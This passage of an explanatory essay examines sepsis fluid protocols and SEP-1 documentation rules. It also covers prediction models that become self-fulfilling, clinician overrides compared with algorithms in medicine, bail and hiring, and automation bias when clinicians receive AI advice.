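Hart saw a dialysis catheter. Another clinician might hear crackles in both lungs, which the CLOVERS trial treated as a sign of fluid overload and grounds for exclusion, according to Jorda and colleagues. Someone has to enter such findings in the record before software can use them, and in an emergency that often happens after treatment has begun. Some relevant facts, such as a history of dialysis, may already be in the record, but they don't help if the hospital has not connected them to the fluid order.

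Other useful facts do not exist yet when the flag appears. Nobody knows how a patient will respond to the first half-litre until the patient has had it. A protocol that commits staff to the full dose at the start prevents them from adjusting the dose to the patient's response.

### High risk and high benefit

A flag picks out patients who are likely to have a disease or a bad outcome, but these are not necessarily the patients treatment helps most.

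An experiment with students shows how much the two groups can differ. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied 25,167 students at three New York community colleges who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. Extra text and email reminders, sent to a randomly chosen half, raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then used the results to estimate what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students.

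Reminding the half of students least likely to apply, the obvious group to choose with a risk model, would have achieved less than a third of the total gain. Reminding a random half would have achieved about 50%, and reminding the half with the largest estimated effect about 68%. The students least likely to apply were probably also the hardest to persuade, while many others needed only a reminder. These figures do not carry over to hospitals, because reminders are a weak treatment and treating sepsis is very different from getting students to fill in a form. But the experiment shows that choosing people by risk can be worse than choosing them at random.

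*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Among people with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the usual kind of criterion, intensive treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.7 percentage points. Among people predicted by a model to benefit, it lowered the risk by 9.4 points. Inoue helped to develop this method of selection, and the comparison comes from a single trial, so the size of the gap needs confirmation in other patients. Benefit does sometimes rise with risk. Cholesterol-lowering drugs, for example, generally help people at high risk of a heart attack more than people at low risk.

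For sepsis, the closest evidence concerns early goal-directed therapy, the treatment from which the bundle grew. It made no difference on average in the ProCESS and ARISE trials, but Shah and colleagues suspected that it helped some patients and harmed others. In *Heterogeneity in the Effect of Early Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock*, they randomly divided the trials' hospitals into two sets, using one to train models of each patient's response and the other to test them. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* reports that among the fifth of patients with the worst predicted response, 31% died with the protocol and 23% with usual care. Among the fifth with the best, the figures were 21% and 31%.

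If these differences are real, the protocol caused about as many deaths in some patients as it prevented in others. The differences come from old data, and no new trial has confirmed them yet. The patients who seemed to be harmed were younger and had lower creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail, so a clinician who made exceptions only for old patients with bad kidneys might have missed most of them. The analysis could not tie the differences to any one component of the protocol.

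Even a low risk score can mislead. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because such patients had often received intensive hospital care and recovered. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. The model had correctly estimated their risk with that care, which differs from their risk without it.

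Van Geloven and colleagues recommend building models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment a doctor is considering, such as one litre of fluid or two. These predictions address the decision directly, but they are harder to make because trials are usually too small and too selective, and ordinary records reflect doctors' reasons for treating some patients differently from others.

### Predictions that make themselves true

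A model can become more accurate because acting on it has harmed people. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with radiotherapy for patients dying of cancer. A hospital that has been treating everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they are expected to die soon. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited and still treats those who did not.

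Suppose there are 50 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast ones. When everyone is treated, 30 of the patients with slow tumours and 20 of those with fast tumours survive six months. After the change, 30 of those with slow tumours still survive, but only 10 of those with fast tumours do. The model's area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Anyone who monitored only the model's accuracy would call the change a success, even though ten more patients died.

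Sepsis protocols, by contrast, give more treatment to patients at high risk, so a prediction makes itself true when the treatment is harmful. For example, a hospital might start giving large volumes of fluid to patients with high scores from a model that predicts death. If the fluid kills some of them, the gap in mortality between high and low scores widens and the model looks better, whereas saving some of them narrows the gap and makes the model look worse.

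Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove results of this kind for a simple case, where the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. Sepsis care never fit that case, so a hospital cannot infer its protocol's effect from a change in the area under the curve. But the proof does show that good accuracy after launch is not evidence of safety.

They also examine calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. If a model stays well calibrated after doctors start using it, either their treatment decisions have not changed or the changes did not affect the outcome, so a model that improves care should lose some of its calibration.

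A sepsis flag usually predicts a diagnosis, and the treatment it triggers can affect who counts as having sepsis. Giving fluid cannot create an infection, but definitions like the one used in San Diego depend partly on what staff ordered. An automatic bundle guarantees the blood culture and starts the antibiotics. If the fluid then damages a patient's breathing, the record may show organ failure too. The flag could then be counted as correct even though the patient never had sepsis.

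Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a fixed cut-off can make such an error permanent. In their hypothetical example, a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted survival of such patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital will not find out because it no longer tries ECMO on them.

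A prediction can block learning even when it changes no outcome. If a patient would have died with or without treatment, withholding it does no harm, but the death still looks like proof that the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats such cases as self-fulfilling too, because nobody can learn from the death what treatment would have done.

### How automatic treatment spoils the data

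Successful treatment makes correct predictions look wrong. If a model warns of septic shock and staff prevent it with fluid and a steroid, the record shows a warning with no shock after it. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models leading to the most effective treatment may therefore look the least accurate.

Suppose one hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment. The automatic treatment prevents half of those cases, so 20 patients go into shock. Another hospital's model also flags 100 patients, but only 20 of them would go into shock without treatment, and the treatment helps none of them. Both hospitals record 100 flags and 20 cases of shock, so those totals can't distinguish a good model with a useful treatment from a poor model with a useless one.

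When a flag is only advisory, some flagged patients go untreated, and comparing their outcomes with those of the treated ones gives at least a rough idea of what the treatment achieves. The comparison is biased because clinicians had reasons for not treating those patients. When the flag is hardwired to treatment, there may be no untreated flagged patients to compare.

Hospitals also retrain their models on recent records, which can make matters worse. In the hospital with the good model, treatment has cut the flagged patients' risk of shock from 40% to 20%. A new model trained on these records will predict a 20% risk for such patients. If the hospital flags patients above 30%, it will stop flagging them, staff will no longer treat them automatically, and their risk will return to 40%. After the next retraining, the hospital will flag them again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model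 updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that repeated retraining can cause a lasting oscillation of this kind. Under other conditions, the predictions settle at a value that includes the effect of the model's own warnings. They compare the mistake to concluding from a mild flu season that nobody needs the vaccine any more.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues used simulations to estimate the damage, with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They looked at specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model leaves unflagged. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% when a kidney injury model was already in use. This second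 result matters for hospitals that run several models, because treatment prompted by one model alters the data for the others. The size of these simulated losses depends on how effective the researchers assumed the treatment to be.

In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients' care a model has influenced. Analysts could then give those patients' outcomes less weight, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. This works less well when treatment is automatic, because the model has influenced every flagged patient's care, and discounting all their outcomes leaves little to learn from.

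A more reliable remedy is to leave the automatic treatment off for some randomly chosen patients and let their clinicians decide how to treat them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials of this sort, which give some randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical and regulatory limits may rule out untreated comparison groups. Few hospitals would withhold antibiotics from people with probable sepsis to check their software, but the comparison group in these trials can still receive ordinary care.

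A rigid rule does have one advantage for research. If every patient who scores 30 gets the bundle and no patient who scores 29 does, the two groups should be nearly identical apart from the treatment, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of its effect. The method fails if clinicians often treat patients below the cut-off or leave those above it untreated. It also measures the bundle's effect only for patients near the cut-off, and it cannot separate the effect of the fluid from that of the antibiotics, because patients get both or neither.

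## When does case-by-case judgment do better than the rule?

Letting clinicians make exceptions to the sepsis bundle works better overall than applying it rigidly only if they don't wrongly withhold treatment from too many patients. Psychologists have studied experts' judgment in such choices since the 1950s, and economists have since measured it in courts and hiring offices. Most of their results favour fixed rules over case-by-case judgment.

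### The formula and the broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. In clinical prediction an expert uses judgment to weigh the facts, while in statistical prediction a formula fixed in advance combines them and nobody adjusts the answer. In each of the roughly 20 studies that had compared the two methods by then, the formula did at least as well as the experts, although many of the formulas were crude.

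A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while an expert may weigh them differently when tired or right after a bad case. The formula's weights can also come from the outcomes of earlier cases. Experts often never learn how their cases turned out, so they can hold a mistaken belief for a whole career.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. But a court still has to decide his case, and a judge who expects every such delinquent to reoffend will be right about 80% of the time. She can do better only if she can tell which ones won't.

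Meehl accepted that case-by-case judgment sometimes does better than the rule. In his example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can check for one, and everyone agrees that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

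In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions of this kind. Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go to the cinema on each of 100 nights and is right on 90. On two of the ten nights it gets wrong, he has a broken leg. A friend who overrides the formula only on those two nights is right 92 times. If she also overrides it on ten ordinary nights because he sounds tired, and tiredness doesn't affect whether he goes, she loses about nine correct predictions and gains one. She is then right about 84 times, fewer than the formula, even though she was right on both broken-leg nights.

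Doctors may be doing something similar with sepsis. Nearly all the physicians surveyed in the US trial of a simple sepsis alert had held back the full fluid dose, mostly because they feared fluid overload. Some of their patients probably had weak hearts or failing kidneys, but it is hard to believe that nearly all did.

That criticism assumes the rule is right for the typical patient, and no trial has shown that 30 mL/kg works better than a smaller dose. Meehl's evidence is therefore a good reason to trust a well-tested model to identify who has sepsis, but a much weaker reason to give every patient the same dose.

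### Overrides in courts and hiring

Meehl mostly compared experts with formulas. Someone deciding whether to override a formula has already seen its answer, which could make the task easier. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well bail judges make this decision, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases overall, and in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention.

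These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers took advantage of the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how often such defendants get into trouble when free. The researchers used this to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release:

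Effect of a judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The release rates have to match, because otherwise a judge who simply prefers to release more people would look bad at assessing risk.

On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

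The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put far more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

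These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes with the defendant on a video link, so they had little chance to notice anything like a dialysis catheter. A nurse who examines a patient has more to go on, so bedside overrides may be better than the bail results suggest. A hospital could try to let only its best staff override, but it would struggle to identify them. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the researchers' estimates were generally too imprecise to tell how well a particular judge had done.

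Hiring managers had similar trouble. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job. Half of the workers in this job left within about 99 days. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over someone with a better rating. The 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

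Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time. This suggests that managers sometimes made exceptions without knowing anything useful, since exceptions based on useful knowledge should have led to better hires. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

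Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. The pattern held when they kept only applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where that explanation is less likely. To test whether individual exceptions were correct, they compared applicants whom managers passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers hired as exceptions were not noticeably faster either.

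Evidence on doctors' departures from guidelines is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues, who studied treatment of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how patients respond did not justify most departures. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. This may be because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

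### Tests in which everyone has the same facts

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

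The physicians would have done better still by accepting every answer the AI gave. The researchers' counts imply that the AI's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time, five points more than the physicians got with its help. The system ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model well behind today's best, so the gap would probably be wider now. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials, by Goh and Everett and their colleagues, in which physicians working with AI also showed no clear advantage over AI alone.

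Such tests give the physician and the model the same written facts, so they leave out the best reason for an override, which is that the physician knows something decisive that the model doesn't. In practice, clinicians also see things that models working from electronic records mostly lack. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Scientific American the examples of how patients walk and how they answer questions. These experiments are therefore good evidence against second-guessing a model on the facts it already has, but they provide little evidence about whether a nurse who has just examined the patient should override it.

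### Following bad advice

People who are free to override may also fail to do so when they should. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists also saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

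Training in AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, half of the physicians could consult error-free ChatGPT suggestions on six cases, and the other half could consult suggestions with errors planted in three of the six. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap does not show how the physicians would have done alone. It combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, though the newsletter treats it as the harm from using AI.

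*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong AI recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. Specialists may defer less, since the same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mostly on their own judgment.

The total harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists adopted the wrong answer in 12 of those. Sepsis flags are wrong far more often. Frequent errors can also lead to algorithm aversion, the habit of ignoring a tool after seeing it fail, so some staff at a hospital with a poor model may follow it too readily while others ignore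 it.

How advice is presented can matter as much as whether it is right. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 cases in which the physician started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. A sepsis flag tied to a protocol comes as an instruction, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites a study in which clinicians agreed more with advice phrased as an instruction than with neutral information.

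Emergency staff also have little time, but research on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. About 7% of the time, experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. A time limit did not make this more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI and made their errors larger. Some earlier studies found that people relied on automation less when time was short.

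People may also follow advice to protect themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain in the period just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates barely changed, so following the recommendations more often had not made their decisions more accurate. Advice can also protect judges who want to be lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations, and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She thinks the recommendations made mistakes less harmful to the judges. A nurse who expects discipline for departing from a protocol, as Melissa Beebe did at UC Davis,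 has a similar reason to follow it.

### Was Hart's override a good one?

No study has directly tested which overrides help, but the evidence on judges, managers and clinicians suggests some conditions under which they do. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a woman on dialysis meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Overriding the rule is more promising when the person has information the rule does not use. The better bail judges seem to have had such information, while physicians answering written questions did not. Hart had seen the catheter, but the protocol still called for the usual fluids.

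Case-by-case judgment also does better when colleagues can check the fact behind it and that fact bears directly on the action. The charge nurse could have confirmed the catheter by looking at the patient. Beebe told Scientific American that she sometimes senses something is wrong from how a patient's skin looks or feels. A hunch like that is a good reason to examine the patient again but a poor one to cancel treatment, because nobody else can verify it and the weaker judges presumably trusted their hunches too.

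The catheter was directly relevant to the decision about fluids, but it was less decisive than a broken leg, which makes a trip to the cinema almost impossible. Studies of kidney patients do not rule out either benefit or harm from fluids, and this woman's blood pressure was dangerously low, so she may have needed some. The catheter was a strong reason to stop and call a physician, but a weaker reason to give no fluid at all. In Perrone's version of the story, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion, which is consistent with this interpretation.

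People also need to learn how their overrides turn out, and Hart could learn this only in part. He could see how the woman did on dopamine, but not how she would have done on the full dose of fluid. Similarly, a bail judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have behaved well if released. Hart's story also probably reached reporters partly because a physician sided with him. Nurses who refuse to give fluid and turn out to be wrong have little reason to talk to a magazine, so we can't tell from his case how often such refusals are right.

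Finally, people must be able to refuse safely, and it is not clear that Hart could. Scientific American writes that his objection was taken "as defiance", and the physician who settled the matter overheard the argument by chance. A newer nurse might have noticed the same catheter and started the fluids anyway.

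## How are exceptions documented, and what does the paperwork change?

Under SEP-1, a clinician who withholds fluid needs a good reason and must document it in a form the rules accept. CMS has loosened those rules over the years. In Adam Hart's story, a physician gave dopamine and no fluid to a woman on dialysis. Even under the 2025 rules, that physician would probably have failed the measure if the note had said only that her kidneys had failed.

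### From refusal to reason

Sepsis Alliance's *SEP 1 Core Measure* reproduces the specification for early 2018, which lists 30 mL/kg of fluid for patients in septic shock and no smaller amount. Doctors had one way to avoid this requirement. In ICD10monitor's *SEP-1 Adapts to Volume Concerns*, the emergency physician Erica Remer points out that if patients, or people authorised to speak for them, refused the fluid, the case dropped out of the measure. She suggested that doctors explain the risk to patients with failing hearts or kidneys, tell them they could decline, and record the answer. This arrangement relied on patients to refuse a treatment their own doctor already thought unwise, although telling patients about a risk is good practice.

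From January 2022, CMS accepted a smaller fluid volume if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant documented the volume and a reason for it. *SEP-1 adapts to volume concerns*, from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, attributes the change to worries about patients with heart or kidney failure. The exception applies only to the fluid target, so the patient still needs antibiotics and blood cultures on time. An ordinary bedside nurse cannot invoke it. Hart could notice the catheter, but someone authorized to order fluids had to write the reason.

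By 2024 the rules also required the clinician who ordered the smaller volume to document the reason for it. In CMS's August 2024 questions and answers, a teaching hospital complained that several doctors often ordered fluid for the same patient, and that it frequently failed the exception even though one of them had written the reason. CMS dropped the requirement for patients discharged from January 2025 onward. CMS's April 2025 webinar describes a 60-kilogram patient whose full dose would be 1,800 mL. Dr Smith orders 500 mL, and two hours later an advanced practice nurse writes that the low blood pressure "resolved after 500 mL". The 500 mL is now enough to pass, but a year earlier the same care and notes would have failed because Dr Smith had not written the reason.

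Version 5.18a of the manual applies to patients discharged in 2026. The notices from Quality Reporting Center and in CMS's *Addendum Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures* (2025) mention new diagnosis codes and the end of an exclusion for COVID-19, but no change to the fluid rule. The 2025 wording therefore probably still applies, although the complete list of changes is in separate release notes. CMS's *Updated Specifications Manual* (2026) announces revised guidance on the sepsis bundle for 2027 but does not specify whether the revisions affect fluids.

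Unlike the fluid clause, the COVID-19 exclusion removed the whole case from the measure. CMS's *SEP-1 and the 2021 Sepsis Guidelines Update* (2022) explains that clinicians were giving these patients fluid differently, and CMS did not want hospitals to fail for it. The exclusion depended on what clinicians had written. In one of the 2025 examples, a physician writes at 6:30 that she suspects COVID-19, and the test comes back negative at 11:30. The patient is still excluded, because no clinician wrote within six hours that it was not COVID-19. In a second example, the negative result also appears in a doctor's note, so the patient is not excluded.

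### What counts as a reason

In an August 2024 webinar for hospital staff, CMS explained the fluid rules in version 5.16 of the manual. The table lists some of the webinar's examples. CHF stands for congestive heart failure, and a dash means the example gives no body weight.

| What the chart contains | Full dose | Volume needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| "No fluids due to volume overload" | – | Full dose |
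| "CHF, concern with overload, 0 mL ordered" | 3,150 mL | 3,150 mL |
| A goal of 100 mL because of heart failure | – | 100 mL |
| "Ordering 250 mL due to pneumonia" | – | 250 mL |
| 250 mL for "Fluid overload", then 250 mL for "Hypotensive but improving" | 2,700 mL | 500 mL |
| "Only give 1000 mL due to CHF", then 500 mL with no reason | 2,250 mL | 1,000 mL |

The doctors in the first three rows made almost the same decision, but only the third can pass. CMS explains that an order for 0 mL is not an order for fluid and cannot meet the required rate of more than 125 mL an hour. Any volume above zero can count if it runs at that rate. Staff may even use the 100 mL to dilute an antibiotic, as long as it runs in within about 48 minutes.

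Two patients can therefore get the same treatment, only an antibiotic in 100 mL of salt solution. If one doctor writes "no fluids due to volume overload" and the other orders a goal of 100 mL for the same reason, the first case fails and the second passes. The first doctor's exception may be medically sound, but it isn't recorded in the required way, so it lowers the hospital's score just as neglect would.

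The minimum infusion speed creates a similar problem. In Perrone's version of Hart's story, the woman received a slow infusion. At 100 mL an hour, none of it would have counted, even if that speed was sensible for someone whose kidneys could not remove the water.

A hospital can withhold fluid without failing the measure on three grounds, each of which excludes the case: the patient has an implanted pump that assists the heart, the patient or an authorised advocate refuses fluid, or measurements of the heart's output show that fluid would not help. Kidney failure is not a ground for exclusion. For the third ground, a note that the patient is "unlikely to respond to fluid resuscitation based on cardiac output" is enough. The chart need not include the measurement or the method used to make it.

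A poor reason can also easily satisfy the form. In 2022 CMS described the full dose as the default unless there was a "compelling reason" to give less, such as end-stage kidney disease. But the manual does not restrict the reasons, as the pneumonia example was meant to show. Pneumonia is a common cause of sepsis and doesn't by itself explain why a patient should get a tenth of the usual fluid. A reviewer still accepts it, consistent with a CMS presenter's comment about a different entry that "we abstract at face value".

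Reading charts at face value keeps the scoring consistent between hospitals, but it means that the rule checks only that a reason exists.

The explanation also has no deadline and can be written later in the stay, although staff must order and start the smaller volume of fluid between six hours before and three hours after the blood pressure falls or shock begins. This suits emergency doctors, who treat first and write afterwards, and it allows a hospital that spots a failing chart to ask a doctor for the missing sentence. The 2025 guidance kept the open list of reasons and the ban on a volume of zero, and CMS presented no change to the rules on late notes or antibiotic fluid.

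### Where the wording decides the result

In two respects the measure is looser than "30 mL/kg in three hours" suggests. An order for up to 10% less than the full dose needs no reason, according to the slides from the 2024 webinar. A patient who gets 29 mL/kg therefore passes if that is what the clinician ordered, and fails if the clinician ordered 30. The three-hour limit applies to ordering and starting the fluid, not to finishing it. At 126 mL an hour, the slowest speed that counts, the full dose for a patient of 82 kilograms would take:

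2,460 mL / 126 mL per hour ≈ 19.5 hours

That patient could pass the fluid step without having received anything like the treatment the guideline describes.

Other patients get enough fluid but are recorded as falling short. In one example, an ambulance crew starts a litre of salt solution for an 87-kilogram patient, whose full dose is 2,610 mL, and the hospital gives two litres more. The crew recorded when the litre started but not its rate, duration or end time, so the reviewer has to ignore that litre and count the patient as 610 mL short.

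The wording of the notes also affects which body weight is used. For obese patients, clinicians may base the dose on ideal weight instead of actual weight. In another example, a physician assistant uses the ideal weight of 75 kilograms for a patient who weighs 125, but records a body mass index of 29, just under the cut-off for obesity. The target therefore stays at 3,750 mL instead of falling to 2,250 mL. If a doctor had written that the patient was obese, the lower target would have applied, even if a nurse had recorded an index below 30.

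The rules on revising an order matter more for patients. For example, a 62 kg patient's blood pressure falls at 18:00, and at 18:30 a physician orders 250 mL of fluid for "mild hypotension". At 22:00 the patient is worse, and the physician writes "Ordering 30 mL/kg due to septic shock". Because this note comes within six hours of the first order, the target goes back up to 1,860 mL. But fluid has to be ordered within three hours of the fall in blood pressure, so the larger order appears to be an hour too late, and the case would fail. If the physician had not ordered more, 250 mL would have been enough to pass.

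Here, a hospital fails if the doctor starts with a small volume and gives more when the patient needs it. A similar approach passes in an example from the 2025 webinar's slides, where a 90 kg patient gets 500 mL for low blood pressure and then goes into shock. The doctor writes that he is "adding 20 mL/kg", another 1,800 mL. Both orders are on time and include reasons, so the target is their total, 2,300 mL, and the case passes. Doctors can escalate without failing, but they have to do it early and describe it as an addition.

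### How hospitals build the reasons into orders

Few emergency doctors will know all this, so hospitals build the exception into the order sets doctors use for the fluid. Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated* announces such a change to the hospital's emergency, inpatient and perinatal order sets, starting Monday, March 4, a date that fits 2024. The clinician chooses the type and amount of fluid. For patients who are not obese, the clinician then indicates whether the dose is 30 mL/kg and, if it is not, selects the reasons for the exception.

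This puts the volume, the reason and the clinician's name in one place, as the rules at the time required. It also lets the clinician depart from the standard dose in a few clicks, without calling a supervisor. But with any such list, a doctor can pick the first plausible entry. "Concern for fluid overload" could mean that she heard fluid in the lungs, or only that the patient was 80.

An undated emergency department manual from Loma Linda University Medical Center in California shows how a scoring rule can turn into a treatment rule. It tells doctors who do not want to give the full dose to place a "fluid exclusion order" and order 500 mL, "or any amount you feel comfortable with", because "CMS states we cannot give zero fluids".

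Under CMS's rule, a chart with zero fluid fails the measure, and in 2022 CMS stressed that the specifications are not guidelines for patient care. A doctor at Loma Linda could still order 100 mL, and most patients will tolerate 500. CMS introduced the exception to prevent harm from fluid, but a doctor who believes that a patient should have no extra fluid, and who follows the manual, will give some anyway for the sake of the score.

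In the manual's software, accepting an alert for possible sepsis without changing anything opens the sepsis order set. A later alert, for patients with severe sepsis or shock, prompts the doctor to finish the 30 mL/kg of fluid, document an exclusion, or record an examination showing that more fluid would not help. Doctors who stopped at 1,500 mL because the blood pressure recovered can choose that as their reason. These are all legitimate options, and the request for an examination would prompt one that a busy doctor might have skipped. This is a better design than a bare order to give the fluid, though doctors still have to explain giving less, while they can give the full 30 mL/kg without justification, even to a patient on dialysis.

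### Has the clause changed care?

Scores alone don't show whether the clause changed treatment. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital qualify for fluid, and 60 get the full dose while 40 get less. Before 2022, 60 would have passed the fluid step. If clinicians now write a reason for 30 of the other 40, 90 pass, even though nobody's treatment has changed. The clause could also have allowed cautious doctors to order less fluid for patients they would once have given the full dose. That would change treatment a great deal but might not change the score.

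For the fluid step, reviewers enter one of four values, and they enter the same value for a patient who got 30 mL/kg as for one who got 250 mL with a documented reason. Anyone counting the exceptions would have to go back to the charts.

The effect of the clause on fluid volumes and deaths is therefore still unknown. The main studies of SEP-1 can't be used to determine it, because they mostly cover patients treated before 2022. Rhee and colleagues' chart review ran to 2022, but three of its four years came before the clause. CMS also introduced the clause everywhere at once, as it had SEP-1. But hospitals have added reason lists to their order sets at different times. Comparing the fluid volumes that patients with heart or kidney failure received before and after each hospital's change would be a fair test of the lists, though not of the clause.

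### Exceptions in British general practice

Britain has a much larger record of exceptions because its health service counted them. In 2004 it began paying family doctors partly by results, under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. A practice earned more when a larger share of its patients met a target, such as controlled blood pressure among people with diabetes. Doctors could leave a patient out of the calculation, which the scheme called exception reporting. The accepted grounds included a recent diagnosis, a drug that would be unsafe for the patient, a refusal, and failure to respond to three invitations.

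Excluding patients who miss the target raises a practice's score, which gave practices an obvious way to cheat. If 60 of a practice's 100 patients with diabetes meet the target, its score is 60%. If the doctors exclude 20 of the 40 who don't, the score rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, without any change in anyone's health.

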